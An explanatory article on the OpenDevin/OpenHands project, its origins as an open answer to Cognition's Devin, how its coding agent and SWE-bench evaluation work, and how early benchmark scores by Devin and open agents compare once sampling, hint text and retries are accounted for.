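# OpenDevin, OpenHands and the open-source response to Devin

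## Devin's claim and the projects that answered it

OpenHands is an open-source platform for AI coding agents, programs that use a language model to write, run and repair software with little human help. It began in March 2024 as OpenDevin, a public attempt to replicate Devin, a product that the startup Cognition had announced on 12 March as "the first AI software engineer". Cognition reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, while the best earlier system had resolved fewer than 5%. Cognition kept Devin's code private. Volunteers opened the OpenDevin repository within a day of the announcement, and the project has since grown into a company with venture funding and a commercial product.

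### Coding agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. It can suggest a change to a program, but it cannot open the program's files, run the code or receive the resulting error messages. A coding agent adds software, which developers call the scaffold, to do these things. At each step the scaffold sends the model the task and a record of the steps so far, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to search the code for a function name. The scaffold runs the command, usually in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and adds the output to the record. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the run reaches a limit.

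An agent's score depends on both its model and its scaffold. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that on one subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold that only looked up relevant files for it, and 28.3% with a later one named CodeR.

### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. Users of a project report a bug or ask for a feature by opening an "issue". A developer may respond with a "pull request", a set of changes that the project's maintainers can accept. Each task is built from an issue and the pull request that resolved it, which is split into the repair, known as the gold patch, and the tests that came with it.

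The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human repair, but not the repair itself (the gold patch) or the tests. An evaluation harness then turns the agent's edits into a patch (a file listing the changes), applies it to a clean copy of the code and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human repair and passed after it, so a pass indicates that the agent has fixed the problem. The second group passed both before and after, so a failure means that the agent has broken something else. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

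This makes scoring automatic and repeatable, but the developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not every correct one. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that the library ignores a setting called "copy". The hidden test checks for a deprecation warning with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion the agent never sees, so an agent could make the setting work and still fail.

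Two smaller versions of the benchmark appear often in later results. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, chosen to make evaluation cheaper, and they are easier on average than the full set. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released with the benchmark's creators in August 2024, has 500 tasks and is meant to exclude unfair ones. OpenAI had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each task, and discarded the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer reported a serious fault. The reviewers found that 38.3% of the examined tasks had issue text that was too vague and 61.1% had tests that might reject a valid solution.

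Scores on the different versions can't be compared directly. With the best open scaffold OpenAI tried, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the full set and 33.2% of Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), after finding remaining faults in 59.4% of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently. It also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the gold patches or task descriptions from memory.

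### What Cognition measured

Devin's 13.86% score comes from a random quarter of the full SWE-bench benchmark. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report*, published on 15 March 2024, Devin attempted 570 tasks and resolved 79. The margin of error for a sample of that size is nearly three percentage points either way, which is small compared with the lead Cognition claimed.

For each task, Cognition gave Devin a standard prompt with the issue text and a copy of the repository. It deleted all later changes from the copy's history and removed the link to GitHub so Devin could not fetch the human-written fix. It set up the Python environment beforehand and stopped each run at 45 minutes. Afterwards, it restored any test files Devin had altered, extracted the remaining edits as a patch and ran the benchmark's tests.

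Both comparison figures came from Claude 2, a 2023 Anthropic model, working without an agent's tools. In the "unassisted" setting, a separate search program picked out files that resembled the issue text, and Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks. In the "assisted" setting, it received the exact files that needed editing and resolved 4.80%. Devin had to find the files itself, which was harder than the assisted setting, but it could run code, read the errors and try again. Cognition acknowledged that neither baseline was strictly comparable and used the higher one in its main chart. Some of the threefold gap must still reflect the difference between an agent and a bare model, regardless of who built the agent.

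In one scikit-learn task that Cognition described, Devin's first edit copied a line from the issue that used a variable before it was defined. The tests failed, and Devin corrected the line. Of the successful runs, 72% took more than ten minutes, which Cognition took as a sign that being able to iterate helped. Another scikit-learn task required adding the same option to a series of dataset loaders. Devin added it to several but missed two, so the task counted as a failure.

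In a side experiment on 100 tasks, Cognition showed Devin the hidden tests in advance, and the success rate rose to 23%. One newly solved task, from the web framework Django, required an error message whose exact wording nobody could have guessed from the issue. Cognition rightly kept the 23% figure separate from the headline score.

Cognition published its harness and Devin's edits on GitHub, so outsiders could re-run the tests on the patches, and some soon did. But they could not run Devin to produce new patches under the same conditions, or work out how much of the score was due to the underlying models, because Cognition kept the scaffold and prompts private and did not name the models. Outsiders also had only Cognition's word that it had inspected the successful runs by hand to make sure Devin had not found the answers online.

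### The start of OpenDevin

OpenDevin's GitHub repository was created at 03:33 UTC on 13 March 2024, the day after Devin's launch (OpenDevin, 2024). Neubig (2025), in *One Year of OpenHands*, dates the project's start to 12 March, probably because it was still that evening on the American east coast. Binyuan Hui and Junyang Lin, members of the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of open language models, created the project and named it in homage to Devin.

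*OpenHands* (Hevesi, 2024) collects the early contributors' memories of those weeks. Robert Brennan, who had worked on product and engineering at open-source companies, searched Google for "is Devin open source?" and found a repository with nothing to run, only a paragraph announcing a plan to build Devin in the open. Graham Neubig, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed how many GitHub users had already starred (in effect, bookmarked) the near-empty page. Hui and Lin wanted to begin with an architecture diagram and a plan. Neubig offered instead to use Claude that same night to produce an interface that looked like Devin's, and they agreed. Xingyao Wang, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois who had hoped to build something like Devin by the end of the PhD, heard about the project from a friend the next morning and brought existing research on agents into it.

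Starting with the interface went against research habits, as Brennan told Hevesi, but it gave volunteers something to look at before the agent could do anything. Cognition's demonstration video also helped by showing everyone which features to build.

By May the stated aim of OpenDevin was to "replicate, enhance, and innovate upon Devin", and the project invited code, evaluation work and bug reports from anyone. The software used the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell it with very few conditions. By July more than 160 people had contributed to the code, according to the project's first paper, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024). The paper's 24 authors came from universities in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Australia and Vietnam, and from companies including Alibaba; five listed no institution. The paper already described Devin as only an initial inspiration, since the software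 had expanded to web browsing and other tasks outside programming.

### Other open projects

Later in March 2024, the Indian developer Mufeed VH released Devika, which, like OpenDevin, was an open-source agent openly modelled on Devin. Its stated goal was to match Devin's SWE-bench score. Open agents were still being defined by reference to Cognition's product in September 2026, when International Business Times published *4 Open Source Alternatives to Devin* with both OpenDevin and OpenHands among its tags.

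Other open projects competed with Devin but began independently of it. Paul Gauthier had released Aider, a command-line programming assistant, in 2023. SWE-agent came from the Princeton group that had built SWE-bench, and AutoCodeRover from researchers on automatic program repair at the National University of Singapore. Both appeared in April 2024, weeks after Devin, but grew out of research already in progress. In their comparison of agent frameworks, Wang and colleagues class SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover as specialised software-engineering tools that can run code in a sandbox but lack a graphical interface and a web browser. Devin's launch brought OpenDevin its name and its many volunteers, but OpenDevin also built on existing technical work, adapting its file-editing tools from SWE-agent.

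### From OpenDevin to OpenHands

Investors began writing to the contributors within a week or two of the project taking off, and Brennan sounded out the six people most involved about starting a company. Hui, Lin and a third early contributor, Bowen Li, preferred to keep their jobs at Alibaba and a Chinese research laboratory, so the company went ahead without the two people who had created the repository. *Introducing All Hands AI* (Neubig, 2024) announced the company on 15 July 2024, with Brennan, Wang and Neubig as founders. The argument for a company was that careful interface work and large numbers of experiments needed full-time staff and computing power, which a volunteer community could not supply.

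The project took the name OpenHands about six weeks later. A user on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, reported the change and linked to a post by Neubig on X; the post's ID contains a timestamp of 26 August 2024. OpenHands lists the renaming in one line of its version 0.9.0 release notes without giving a reason, and Neubig gives none in the anniversary post. The change brought the project's name into line with the company's and removed a competitor's trade name, and one or both of these seems the likely motive.

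All Hands announced $5 million in seed funding on 5 September 2024 (Brennan, 2024, *All Hands Announces $5M to Scale AI Agent for Software Development*). Menlo Ventures led the round, and the individual investors included Thom Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Soumith Chintala, the creator of the machine-learning library PyTorch. According to the announcement, All Hands launched OpenHands in the spring of 2024, but the repository is four months older than the company's public debut. In November 2025 the company, by then also called OpenHands, announced a further $18.8 million in a round led by the investment firm Madrona, with Menlo taking part again.

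The project's own figures show steady growth in the meantime. The last row comes from a company profile that accompanies Brennan's conference talk *Sandboxes Aren't Optional* (2026).

| Date | GitHub stars | Contributors | Downloads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 28,000 | over 160 | not given | Wang and colleagues |
| September 2024 | over 30,000 | 180 | not given | Brennan |
| March 2025 | over 50,000 | over 250 | thousands a day | Neubig |
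| November 2025 | over 60,000 | hundreds | 4 million | OpenHands |
| August 2026 | 85,000 | 500 | over 9 million | Brennan |

Stars measure attention more than use, and many of the repository's 85,000 stars were given to a rather different program from the one it now holds. In 2026 the company introduced Agent Canvas, a new workspace for running agents, which Greene, in *Introducing Agent Canvas*, called the main interface for OpenHands. The release notes in OpenHands' *Agent Canvas 1.16.0* (2026) link to the main repository, while the company has moved the earlier backend to an archive labelled "legacy".

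### The product in late 2026

As of December 2026, OpenHands offers Agent Canvas as free software that developers run on their own machines, a free hosted version for single users that caps the number of conversations, and an Enterprise edition for organisations to run on their own infrastructure. Enterprise adds single sign-on, user roles and spending budgets. All three run agents with the same Python library, the Software Agent SDK, which developers can also use to build their own agents. The company no longer actively maintains its command-line version.

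Much of the emphasis has shifted from single programming tasks to routines that run automatically. A team can schedule an agent to check for outdated dependencies every Monday, or have one review each new pull request. Brethof AI's *OpenHands Agent Canvas review*, based on a short hands-on test, recommended the software with caveats. The software was free and needed no account, but it was still in beta and contacted the maker's analytics service even after the user had declined.

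OpenHands' licensing has become less uniform as its commercial side has grown. Agent Canvas uses the MIT licence, as OpenDevin did. According to an OpenHands project description, the Enterprise code is an exception, because anyone may read it but running it for more than a month requires a paid licence. More recently, OpenHands has advised users to check each repository's licence separately. Agent Canvas can run coding agents from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, instead of OpenHands' own.

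## How the open agent works

Unlike Cognition, OpenDevin published its agent, including the prompts, the code that turned a model's reply into a command, the editing tools and the scripts for running benchmarks. Anyone who doubted a result could change one of these parts and run the task again. But the project's published tests mostly used commercial language models such as GPT-4o and Claude, which outsiders couldn't inspect because their developers don't release them.

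### One step of the loop

OpenDevin keeps a record of past steps, which Wang, Li and colleagues call the event stream. It lists actions and observations, such as the output of a command, in order. The user's instructions go into the same stream, so a user can interrupt a run with a new instruction and the model will receive it at the next step.

At each step, the agent's code converts the stream into messages and sends them to the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. The reply often mixes plain-text reasoning with the action, so the code must identify the type of action before the sandbox can execute it. The result is then added to the stream. The model retains nothing between steps, so all information from earlier steps must come from the stream.

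| Action | What happens | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command | The sandbox runs a Linux command, such as a test suite | The printed output |
| Python code | An interactive Python session runs the code | The result or error message |
| Browser action | A Chromium browser opens a page, clicks, types or scrolls | The page's structure, text or a screenshot |
| Message | The agent writes to the user | The user's reply |
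| Delegation | Another agent takes over part of the task | The outcome of that part |
| Finish | The run ends | Nothing |

OpenDevin starts a new sandbox for each task session, using a Docker container with its own Linux files and programs. It connects the container to a folder the user chooses so that the agent can work on real files. The container protects the rest of the machine, but not the user's code in that folder, from the agent's bad edits.

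Users can supply their own starting environment, and OpenHands adds a small program to it that receives actions and returns observations. This is useful for SWE-bench, whose tasks need different versions of Python and its libraries. OpenHands labels each environment with a code computed from its build files, so researchers can check that they are using the same one.

Delegation lets a general agent hand a task to a specialised one. The default agent, CodeActAgent, has only limited support for the web, so it can delegate browsing to BrowsingAgent, which has its own prompt and a fuller set of browser commands.

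### Writing code instead of filling in forms

CodeActAgent takes its name from research Xingyao Wang led before joining the project. At the time, developers usually defined a list of tools for an agent, and the model acted by naming a tool and giving its inputs in a fixed text format or in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the model write and run Python instead, and called this approach CodeAct.

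Suppose an agent must find the cheapest of ten flights. If each action must follow a fixed form, the agent looks up one price per action and then compares the ten results. With code, it can write a loop that looks up all ten prices and picks the lowest in a single action. The model can also use existing Python packages, and when the code fails, Python's error message helps it correct the mistake. Models are trained on a lot of code, so they need little instruction in the format.

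Wang and colleagues compared code, JSON and text on 17 models, all long since overtaken by newer ones. On tasks that needed one tool call, code was the best format for eight of the models. On 82 tasks that typically required several tools, code gave the highest success rate for 12. GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model, solved 74.4% of these tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. With code, it also needed about two fewer turns on average. Some models did worse with code, including Claude Instant, which fell from 31.7% with JSON to 20.7%. The researchers wrote the 82 tasks to test combinations of tools, where code should help most, so GPT-4 Turbo's 20-point gain is probably near the top of what to expect.

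Later work on desktop computers suggests the same. *CoAct-1* describes an agent that could write scripts as well as click through menus. It completed tasks on the OSWorld benchmark in about 10 steps on average, compared with 15 for leading agents that worked only through the screen. The system also used a separate agent to divide up the work, so writing scripts may not explain the whole difference.

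### Tools for editing files

Editing files with ordinary shell commands is awkward for a model. To change four lines, it often has to rewrite the whole file or write a clumsy search-and-replace command, and neither shows it the result. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued that models need an interface designed for them, just as programmers benefit from a good code editor. They called this the agent-computer interface. It consists of the commands a model can use and the form in which it receives the results.

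SWE-agent's file viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time. An edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the new version. A syntax checker rejects edits that would break the code. Search commands return up to 50 results. If there are more, the model instead gets a message to narrow its search. The designers kept the output short because everything the model receives uses up its limited context and can distract it.

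Yang and colleagues removed or altered these features one at a time and re-ran the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4 Turbo. With the full interface, the model resolved 18.0% of the tasks. The rate fell to 10.3% without the edit command and to 12.7% when the interface showed whole files instead of 100 lines. Removing the syntax checker lowered the rate by three points, but this is weaker evidence because it amounts to nine tasks. A search tool modelled on human editors, which stepped through matches one by one, did worse than no search tool (12.0% against 15.7%). The model tended to go through every match and use up its budget.

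OpenDevin adapted these tools into AgentSkills, a library of Python functions that loads automatically into the agent's Python session. Functions such as `open_file`, `search_dir` and `edit_file` closely follow SWE-agent's commands, and the scrolling functions move 100 lines at a time, as SWE-agent's do. The later version of the OpenHands paper credits Aider as another source for the editing tools. The model can call AgentSkills functions from the code it writes, which is how OpenDevin combined CodeAct with SWE-agent's interface.

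The project kept the library small by adding a function only if a model could not easily write the equivalent code, or if the job required another model, such as one that transcribes speech. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledged that the agent struggled to edit long files even with these functions.

### An illustration: from issue to patch

The following example is invented. A user of a small Python library reports that `to_seconds("1h30m")` returns 3600 when it should return 5400.

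1. The event stream opens with the text of the issue. The model replies with Python code that calls `search_dir("to_seconds")`, and the observation lists a match in `durations.py`.
2. The model opens the file at that line. The code shown reads the first unit, "1h", and ignores the rest.
3. The model writes a short script that reproduces the problem and runs it with a shell command. The script prints 3600.
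4. The model calls `edit_file` to replace three lines with a loop that adds up every unit. The script now prints 5400.
5. The model runs the library's existing tests. One fails, because an empty string used to raise an error and now returns zero. The model adds a check for empty input, and all the tests pass.
6. The model emits the finish action. The evaluation harness collects the edits as a patch and runs the hidden tests.

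Real runs tend to be longer. The median successful SWE-agent run with GPT-4 Turbo took 12 steps. Yang and colleagues found that in these runs the agent usually began by locating or reproducing the fault, then alternated between editing and running code. At least one edit failed in 51.7% of all runs.

### One agent for several kinds of task

OpenDevin's developers wanted an agent that could do more than fix code. In the later version of their paper, Wang, Li and colleagues ran CodeActAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three very different benchmarks without changing its system prompt. It resolved 26.0% of SWE-bench Lite and completed 15.3% of WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as shops and forums. It also correctly answered 52.0% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

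These results show that one scaffold could handle unrelated work at a reasonable level. On the web tasks, however, CodeActAgent delegated to BrowsingAgent, which had its own specialised prompt. BrowsingAgent alone scored 15.5%, so delegating barely lowered the score, but the result is little evidence of how well CodeActAgent could browse unaided. The GPQA score is also hard to interpret, because the best comparison system without OpenHands scored 38.8% using GPT-4, and some of the improvement may come from the newer model.

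Specialised systems still did better on single benchmarks. The best one listed for SWE-bench Lite resolved 27.3% of the tasks, only four tasks more than CodeActAgent, and the best for WebArena reached 20.2%. Their developers could choose the tools, prompts and order of work for one kind of problem. The WebArena leader, for example, used another model to judge failed attempts and then tried again. Training a model for the task can matter even more. On a test of choosing the right programming interface for a request, a small model trained to do this scored 75.0%, compared with 36.4% for CodeActAgent with GPT-4o.

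Extra abilities can also hinder an agent. The project built a variant for GitHub issues that left out web browsing and GitHub access "to avoid confusion to the agent", according to OpenHands' documentation.

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), an outside comparison of seven general-purpose frameworks, found a similar pattern. OpenHands gave the most balanced results in writing new software, but GPTSwarm was best at finding security flaws. OpenHands also used the most tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge, although reusing stored input offset some of the cost.

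### From parsed text to function calls

The early agent had to find the action inside the model's written reply, and a misplaced marker could make a sensible command unreadable. With function calling, the scaffold gives the model a list of named functions and their inputs, and the model returns its choice as structured data. Neubig and Wang (2024) announced the switch on 1 November in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*. The same release also introduced a new Claude model and fixed how the agent moved between folders, so its results can't show how much function calling helped.

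The change is only partly a return to the forms that CodeAct had replaced, because one of the fields the model now fills in can hold any shell command. A current example in OpenHands' documentation builds an agent from two tools, a terminal and a file editor. Training may be one reason structured calls work well. In the original CodeAct experiments, commercial models did comparatively well with JSON on single calls, and the researchers suspected that the models' developers had trained them for it.

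Developers can also use the open scaffold to train models. For *Devstral* (2025), a 24-billion-parameter coding model, developers recorded an agent working in the OpenHands scaffold, used tests to judge its patches and trained the model on the recordings.

### Why the project rebuilt its software

By 2025 the program around the loop had become difficult to maintain. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper accepted at the MLSys 2026 conference, explains why the team redesigned the program as a library that other programs can use. It calls the old software V0 and the new software V1.

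Many of V0's problems came from the mandatory sandbox. The agent ran in one process and its tools in another, so either could crash while the other continued, leaving a corrupted session. On shared servers, one user's heavy browsing could exhaust the memory and crash other users' agents. Developers who wanted an agent to work directly on their own machine needed a way to bypass the sandbox, and the team ended up maintaining duplicate versions of the same tools.

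V0's more than 140 settings, spread over 2,800 lines of code, also caused trouble. The web, command-line and GitHub versions each had their own rules for which setting took priority, so two runs with identical parameters could behave differently. Benchmarks contributed by researchers were in the same repository as the product, and the packages they required caused conflicts. Adding a new behaviour often meant editing the agent's core.

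V1 separates the agent from the applications that use it. The configuration of the agent, its tools and its model can't change after they are created. A single record holds everything that changes during a conversation, including a log of events that the software can add to but not alter. The log is a stricter form of the 2024 event stream. After a crash, the software reloads the log and continues from the last event. When the history grows too long for the model, the software sends the model a summary in place of the older events, but keeps the full log on disk.

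The sandbox is now optional. By default, the agent and its tools run together on the user's machine without isolation, though a developer can move them into a container by changing a few lines of code. The software can have the model rate the risk of each action, then wait for the user's approval before running those rated dangerous. Wang and colleagues concede that malicious text can fool these ratings and that the model doesn't apply them consistently.

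To test reliability, the company ran both versions for its users over the same 15 days. Errors caused by its own software fell from 78.0 to 30.0 per 1,000 conversations. Most of V0's errors were communication failures between the agent and its sandbox, which disappeared once V1 put the two together. The test is therefore good evidence for that change, but weaker evidence for the rest of the redesign. A single bug, since fixed, accounted for most of V1's remaining errors.

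The redesign did not by itself make the agent better at repairing code. With Claude Sonnet 4, both versions resolved 68.0% of SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, V1 resolved 72.8%, compared with 64.6% for the earlier version. The team attributes this gain to V1's support for extended thinking, which lets the model reason longer before it acts.

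## Checking and passing Devin's score in 2024

OpenDevin's volunteers needed a working evaluation harness before they could score their own agent. Cognition had published Devin's patches for all 570 tasks along with the results, so the volunteers ran the patches through their harness to see whether the same ones passed. They mainly wanted to test the harness, but this was also an independent check on Devin's 13.86% score.

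### Re-scoring Devin's patches

OpenDevin used a modified version of the original SWE-bench harness. It reused software environments from one task to the next and tried a second command when the usual one could not apply a patch. OpenDevin ran both Devin's patches and the human developers' gold patches.

| Cognition's result | Tasks | Devin patches that could be applied | Devin patches that passed | Gold patches that passed |
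|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 79 | 76 | 76 | 79 |
| Failed | 491 | 463 | 7 | 371 |
| Total | 570 | 539 | 83 | 450 |

In the three successes that OpenDevin could not confirm, Devin had edited test files, and its edits conflicted with the benchmark's own changes to the tests. The volunteers correctly concluded that Cognition's evaluation did not match the original SWE-bench procedure. The difference looks harmless, though, because Cognition's harness restores the test files before it runs the hidden tests, which would have prevented the conflict. One of the three, scikit-learn-10870, is the task from Cognition's report in which Devin corrected an undefined variable after the tests failed. Devin had copied test code from the issue into the project's test file, as a human programmer might.

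Seven patches that Cognition had marked as failures passed in OpenDevin's run. The volunteers gave no reason. Small differences between the two software environments could explain it, as could tests that don't give the same result every time.

More surprisingly, the gold patches, which are the human developers' own repairs, failed on 120 of the 570 tasks. SWE-bench's creators had accepted only tasks in which the human repair made the tests pass, so the most likely cause is a difference in the rebuilt environment, such as a newer version of some library. An agent could therefore submit the developers' exact fix for one of these tasks and still fail.

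By OpenDevin's count, Devin solved 83 of 570 tasks, or 14.6%. Counting only the 76 successes that both harnesses confirmed lowers the score to 13.3%, and accepting the three disputed patches as well as the seven new ones raises it to 15.1%. Cognition's figure lies within that range. Excluding the 120 faulty tasks raises the score to 83 of 450, or 18.4%. This may be a better estimate of how often Devin solved solvable tasks, but it can't be compared with other agents' published scores unless the same tasks are removed from theirs.

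The re-scoring is good evidence that Devin's patches passed the tests about as often as Cognition reported. It can't show how Devin produced them, because a finished patch doesn't record how many attempts came before it or whether anyone helped. It also doesn't bear on Cognition's demonstration videos, which showed Devin doing other work.

It is also weak evidence of how reliable Devin would be in everyday use. The tasks came from well-kept Python projects with large test suites, and a patch that passes the tests can still be wrong. In *AutoCodeRover*, Zhang and Fan (2024) compared their agent's passing patches on SWE-bench Lite with the developers' fixes. The agent passed the tests on 78 tasks, but its patch did the same thing as the developers' fix on only 51 of them. In some of the others, it fixed only the case mentioned in the issue, while the developers also fixed similar cases. Later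 work raised the same doubt about other agents. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found 176 wrong patches that had passed Lite's tests, and METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reported that maintainers would reject many passing patches.

### The open agents' scores

A published system roughly matched Devin's score almost at once. *MAGIS* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), first posted in March, divided the work among several copies of GPT-4. A "manager" planned the repair, a "custodian" found the relevant files, "developers" made the changes and a "quality assurance engineer" reviewed them. MAGIS resolved 13.94% of its tasks. That percentage matches 80 out of 574, and SWE-bench's creators had tested GPT-4 on a sample of 574 tasks, so MAGIS probably ran on that sample and not on Devin's. Because the tasks differed, its lead of 0.08 percentage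 points doesn't show which system was better.

SWE-agent followed on 2 April, resolving 12.29% of the full benchmark with GPT-4 Turbo. Yang and colleagues put the figure at 12.47%, or 286 of 2,294 tasks, in their paper the next month. AutoCodeRover, also released in April, used GPT-4 to look up classes and functions by name in a parsed version of the program, whereas SWE-agent searched the text of the files. AutoCodeRover then passed what it found to a second agent, which wrote the patch. It resolved 19.0% of Lite in a single run, against 18.0% for SWE-agent. Zhang and Fan estimated that it cost $0.43 a task, against $2.51 for SWE-agent.

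OpenDevin's first widely advertised score was 21% on Lite, for its CodeAct 1.0 agent. The figure appears in an automated summary of a video, *Open Devin best opensource AI software engineer builds and deploy apps*. In May the project raised the score in its README to 25%, according to a commit message quoted in GitHub's *[Feat] A competitive Web Browsing agent*. The lead was changing hands quickly by then. Pesant (2024), in *Introducing Delvin*, announced 23% on Lite for an agent built during a company hack week, then added a note that OpenDevin had reached 25% a day later. On 22 May Aider (2024) reported 26.3%.

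| Date (2024) | Agent | Model | Tasks | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | MAGIS | GPT-4 | probably a 574-task sample | 13.94% |
| 2 April | SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | full set | 12.29% |
| by May | OpenDevin CodeAct 1.0 | not given | Lite | 21% |
| May | OpenDevin | not given | Lite | 25% |
| 22 May | Aider | GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus | Lite | 26.3% |
| by 30 May | AutoCodeRover | GPT-4 | Lite | 19.0% |
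| by 30 May | OpenDevin, without hint text | GPT-4o | Lite | 16.7% |
| 23 July | OpenDevin CodeActAgent 1.8 | GPT-4o | Lite | 22.0% |
| 23 July | OpenDevin CodeActAgent 1.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lite | 26.0% |

Most of the scores above 13.86% in the table come from Lite, and Cognition's report didn't include a Lite score for Devin. The table is therefore weak evidence that open agents had overtaken Devin by early May.

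### Different tasks and small samples

Lite's designers chose self-contained bug fixes and left out issues that relied on images or outside links, or had very short descriptions. Agents score much higher on Lite as a result. SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of the full set and 18.0% of Lite with the same model and tools, and AutoCodeRover went from 12.42% to 19.0%. An agent as good as Devin should therefore score about 20% on Lite, so OpenDevin's 21%, even if taken as reported, was little evidence that it had beaten Devin.

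SWE-agent's 12.47% is a closer comparison, but it covers the full set of 2,294 tasks, and Devin attempted only a quarter of them. Devin resolved 13.86% of its 570 tasks. The standard error is √(0.1386 × 0.8614 / 570), or 0.0145, which gives a 95% interval of about 11.0% to 16.7%. Cognition drew its sample from a fixed set, and correcting for this narrows the interval to between 11.4% and 16.3%. SWE-agent's score falls inside both intervals, so readers could not tell from the headline figures which agent was better.

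Zhang and Fan removed the sampling problem by scoring the open agents on the same 570 tasks as Devin. They could do this for SWE-agent because its developers had published a result for every task.

| Agent | Tasks resolved out of 570 | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | 79 | 13.86% |
| SWE-agent | 77 | 13.51% |
| AutoCodeRover, one run | 72 | 12.63% |

The scores of Devin and SWE-agent differ by two tasks, and Cognition's and OpenDevin's harnesses disagreed on more than two when they scored the same patches. Both open agents also did slightly better on Cognition's random sample than on the full set, which suggests that the sample was a little easy. The results indicate that an open agent had roughly matched Devin by the start of April, three weeks after Devin's launch, but none of them shows an open agent ahead.

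### OpenDevin's hint text

Each SWE-bench task has an optional hint field containing text from comments posted under the issue before the repair began. A comment might name the faulty function or sketch a solution. The official Lite leaderboard accepts only results obtained without these hints.

Paul Gauthier, Aider's creator, had included OpenDevin in the chart published with Aider's 26.3% score. On 30 May he corrected the chart, explaining that OpenDevin had reported results "without noting that hints were used". Its best score without hints was 16.7%, or 50 of Lite's 300 tasks, whereas 25% would be 75 tasks. Hints may not account for the whole difference, since the two scores could come from different versions of the agent.

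The earlier 21% probably depended on hints too, because it is higher than OpenDevin's best result without them. The video summary describes it as a score on the "unassisted" version of Lite, which may have added to the confusion. In SWE-bench, "unassisted" means that the agent has to find the files to edit itself, so an unassisted agent can still read the hints.

The correction from 25% to 16.7% on Lite reverses the comparison with Devin. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover scored 1.3 to 1.5 times as high on Lite as on the 570 tasks used to test Devin. If OpenDevin's agent followed the same pattern, 25% on Lite would correspond to roughly 17–19% on those tasks, comfortably above Devin's score, while 16.7% would correspond to roughly 11–13%, slightly below it.

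OpenDevin adopted the stricter rule in its first paper, on 23 July. Wang and colleagues explain what hint text is and state that none of their results use it. They list 16.7% for version 1.5 of the agent with GPT-4o, the same figure as in Gauthier's correction, and their results table omits the earlier 21% and 25%. By then the project had higher scores to report. Version 1.8 resolved 22.0% with the same GPT-4o model, a gain of 16 tasks that must have come mostly from changes to the scaffold. Its 26.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reflects a newer model.

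### Aider's retries

Aider normally asks a programmer to approve each change, and at the time it could neither search a code base freely nor run commands of its own choosing. It gave the model a condensed map of the repository, listing the important classes and functions, and the model named the files it wanted to edit. For the benchmark, Gauthier wrote a small program that accepted every suggestion automatically and started again when the outcome looked bad. Aider published the program, so the procedure is easy to follow:

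1. Aider receives the issue text and a fresh copy of the repository, and tries to repair the fault with GPT-4o.
2. The program checks that the edits went in cleanly, that the code has no syntax errors and that the project's existing tests pass. Gauthier calls a patch that meets all three conditions "plausible".
3. If the patch is plausible, the program submits it and moves on to the next task.
4. Otherwise it discards the work and starts afresh with Claude 3 Opus, then alternates between the two models for up to six attempts.
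5. If all six fail, it submits the patch with the fewest problems.

A separate script runs the hidden tests only once, on the submitted patch, so 26.3% counts as a pass@1 score despite the retries. On the first attempt, GPT-4o produced 208 plausible patches, but only 61 were correct, and the program could not distinguish them from the other 147.

AutoCodeRover's best-known scores used a different measure, pass@3. Zhang and Fan ran their agent three times on each task and counted the task as resolved if any of the three patches passed the hidden tests. On Devin's 570 tasks this raised the total from 72 to 107, or 18.77%, which they described as higher than Devin's score. A user would have no hidden tests to help choose among the three patches, so the figure can't fairly be compared with Devin's single answer per task. Gauthier had made the same mistake to his own tool's disadvantage by charting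 AutoCodeRover's pass@3 result next to Aider's pass@1. He replaced the AutoCodeRover result in the same correction of 30 May, noting that the project's GitHub page had not labelled it clearly.

However, pass@1 does not account for differences in effort. Aider's first attempt resolved 20.3% of Lite, only four tasks more than a single run of AutoCodeRover. The second attempt added ten tasks and the remaining four added eight. Retrying was a legitimate part of Aider's method, and a programmer could also retry by hand, but it accounted for most of Aider's lead over the other open agents.

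### When an open agent moved ahead

Aider's score of 26.3% on Lite already suggested that it did better than Devin. The rough conversion used for OpenDevin turns that score into between 17% and 20% on Devin's tasks. But the conversion is based on only two other agents, both of which used older models.

In a follow-up post on 2 June, Gauthier compared Aider directly with Devin. He ran Aider on the same 570 tasks that Cognition had used, without hint text and with at most two attempts per task, and reported a pass@1 score of 18.9%. That is 108 tasks, 29 more than Cognition had counted for Devin and 22 more than the 86 Devin gets on the most generous reading of OpenDevin's re-scoring.

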